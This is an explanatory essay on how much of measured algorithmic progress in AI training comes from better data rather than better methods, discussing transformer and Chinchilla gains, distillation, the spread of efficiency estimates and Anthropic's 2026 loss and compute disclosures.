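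The developer may not need less raw data either. If the filter kept one token in ten, to take a hypothetical rate, someone would have to collect 4.8 billion tokens to get 480 million good ones, and the 12-fold saving in training tokens would become a 1.2-fold saving in text collected. This hardly matters for web text, which is cheap to collect, but it matters a great deal for a hospital with a limited number of scans, where throwing most of them away is unlikely to help.

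It is unknown how much of the 3.7-fold gain from recipes came from data efficiency, because the newer recipes could need fewer tokens, fewer parameters or both to reach the same score. Researchers could estimate the savings in tokens and parameters separately by training models with the 2019 and 2025 recipes on the same corpus, using many combinations of model size and token count.

### Algorithms that help more at larger scale

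The strongest evidence for the importance of algorithms comes from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach and colleagues, 2025). The paper compares a modern transformer, the architecture behind almost all current language models, with the LSTM, an older design. According to Epoch AI's February 2026 review of research on software progress, the transformer needed 6.3 times less compute to reach the same loss at 10¹⁵ FLOPs, and 26 times less at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOPs.

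The transformer's advantage grew about fourfold while compute grew 30-fold, so it rose roughly as compute to the power 0.42. If that continued to 10²³ FLOPs, the advantage would be about 14,000-fold. Epoch AI puts the total gain from the paper's innovations, extrapolated the same way, at over 20,000-fold.

Most of that total comes from the move from LSTMs to transformers and from "Chinchilla rebalancing", the discovery that developers had been training models that were too large on too little text. Other innovations contributed little, and their contribution didn't grow with scale.

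Chinchilla rebalancing, one of the two largest algorithmic gains in language modelling, saves compute by using more data. It therefore raised compute efficiency but lowered data efficiency.

These results are compatible with the much smaller 3.7-fold gain from recipes, because the recipe-and-corpus experiment leaves out both of the large changes. Its oldest recipe, GPT-2, is already a transformer. The experiment also used the best model size for every combination of recipe and corpus, so even the 2019 recipe benefited from Chinchilla's finding about how to balance model size and data. The 3.7-fold gain therefore comes mostly from refining an existing architecture.

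The 20,000-fold figure depends on a very long extrapolation. Gundlach and colleagues ran experiments using between 10¹³ and 10¹⁸ FLOPs, and their LSTM experiments stayed below 10¹⁷. An advantage that grows over that range could level off long before 10²³. They also didn't test the contribution of better data.

Gains that depend on scale make the rate of algorithmic progress harder to state. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, imagines a mixture-of-experts model that is 1.1 times as efficient as an ordinary one at 10²⁰ FLOPs and 4 times as efficient at 10²⁵. A developer who invented nothing and only trained larger models would then seem to make algorithmic progress. Davidson guesses that AI companies compare methods every few months, and so expects little effect on their own measurements.

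### Is most algorithmic progress really data progress?

Beren Millidge argued in 2025 that much of the compute saved came from better data. According to Epoch AI, he begins by noting that training data has changed more than model designs have. Developers once trained on barely sorted web pages and now use heavily processed, often synthetic text aimed at the tasks that models should do well. Epoch AI makes a similar point about GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, released almost six years apart. If efficiency had improved tenfold a year, DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, which is hard to believe of two designs that have so much in common.

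Millidge also points to the money spent on data. Surge AI, which supplies training data, had revenue of over $1 billion. This spending is good evidence that developers value better data but weak evidence about efficiency, since they may be buying abilities that no amount of ordinary web text would provide.

Epoch AI finds synthetic data and distillation the most persuasive part of the argument. DistilBERT, an early example of distillation, kept 97% of the performance of the larger language model BERT with 3% of its training compute. But DistilBERT couldn't exist without BERT, and training both took 103% of BERT's compute. Distillation saves training compute overall only if developers would otherwise have trained several models with the full amount of compute. The same applies to synthetic text, where the g in C = D(g + r·f) can be large.

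One objection to Millidge is that specific algorithms already account for most of the measured gain. If transformers and Chinchilla rebalancing together reduced the compute needed by a factor of thousands, data can account for little of the rest. Some studies also tried to exclude distilled models and synthetic data and still found very fast progress.

But this reply works better for the years before 2022 than for the years since. Both large algorithmic changes had happened by then, and their benefit grows only when developers use more compute. Epoch AI notes that capabilities improved over the year before its review without much growth in training compute, and better data explains that more easily than those changes do. So each side may be right about a different period. The 2019–2025 experiment, which starts after transformers arrived and removes the effect of rebalancing, is consistent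 with this.

### How uncertain are the totals?

To work out how much of the saved compute came from data, researchers need to know the total saved, and estimates of that vary widely. Epoch AI found estimates for pre-training that ranged, including error bars, from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. The table puts the main estimates on the same scale.

| Estimate | Yearly gain in compute efficiency | What it leaves out or can't separate |
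|---|---|---|
| Erdil and Besiroglu, image classifiers | 2.5 (1.4 to 8) | most changes in data quality |
| Ho and colleagues, language models | 2.8 (1.5 to 64) | better corpora from better methods |
| Gundlach and colleagues, at 10²³ FLOPs | 2.2 | better data |
| Recipes crossed with corpora, up to 10¹⁹ FLOPs | 1.6 | transformers, rebalancing, synthetic data |
| Epoch AI's best guess, including post-training | 10 (2 to 50) | based on judgement |

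One reason for the spread is that developers often keep their training compute secret and benchmarks become too easy after a few years, so researchers have to fit trends to a handful of models. Some of these fits give absurd results, such as a 30,000-fold gain per year.

Statistical models also have problems. Anson Ho, who led the 2024 study and wrote the review, describes an objection from Parker Whitfill to one of Ho's papers. The paper assumed that software quality depends only on the date, so that all laboratories have equally good methods and data at any given time. Dropping that assumption could make the estimated growth rate up to nine times slower.

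Still, a direct comparison supports the view that progress has been fast. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b took about as much training compute as GPT-3 and does far better on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Epoch AI calculates that this implies a 2- to 5-fold gain in compute efficiency a year. Because the comparison is between finished models, that gain includes the effects of both better data and better methods.

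### What Anthropic has disclosed

In December 2026, Anthropic released information about much larger models. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that most Claude models released that year took less than 10²⁶ FLOPs to train, including some that set new performance records. It draws on a post by Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reports in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) that Kaplan wrote that capability gains had come to depend mainly on algorithmic progress, so training compute is now less informative about a model than its pre-training loss.

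This is useful evidence that efficiency gains continue at the frontier, but it doesn't separate the gains due to data from those due to methods. "Algorithmic progress" in such statements often means everything except additional compute, including better training data. Anthropic also hasn't given a compute figure for each model. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*, points out that a claim about "most" models is consistent with the largest ones having used more than 10²⁶ FLOPs.

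The compute figure includes reinforcement learning after pre-training, according to backslashN. It is less clear whether the figure also includes the compute used to write synthetic training text. 机器之心 reports that Kaplan still considers compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, partly because synthetic data requires so much of it. If Anthropic counts the compute for synthetic data separately, a better corpus could make a training run appear to use less compute even though some of the compute had only shifted to producing the corpus.

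*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) also reports loss figures that point to another source of progress. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same pre-training loss, but they scored about 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index of capabilities. Pre-training loss doesn't depend on the reinforcement learning that follows, so the improvement probably came mostly from that later stage. None of the studies that split progress into data and methods properly measures that stage's contribution.

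Pre-training loss has also begun to fall faster, at least at OpenAI. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that the loss of OpenAI's models on a fixed sample of the company's own code fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. Better code in the training data, better methods and more compute could each have contributed. A laboratory could find out how much each contributed by using last year's recipe on this year's corpus, and this year's recipe on last year's corpus, at a scale that outside researchers can't afford.
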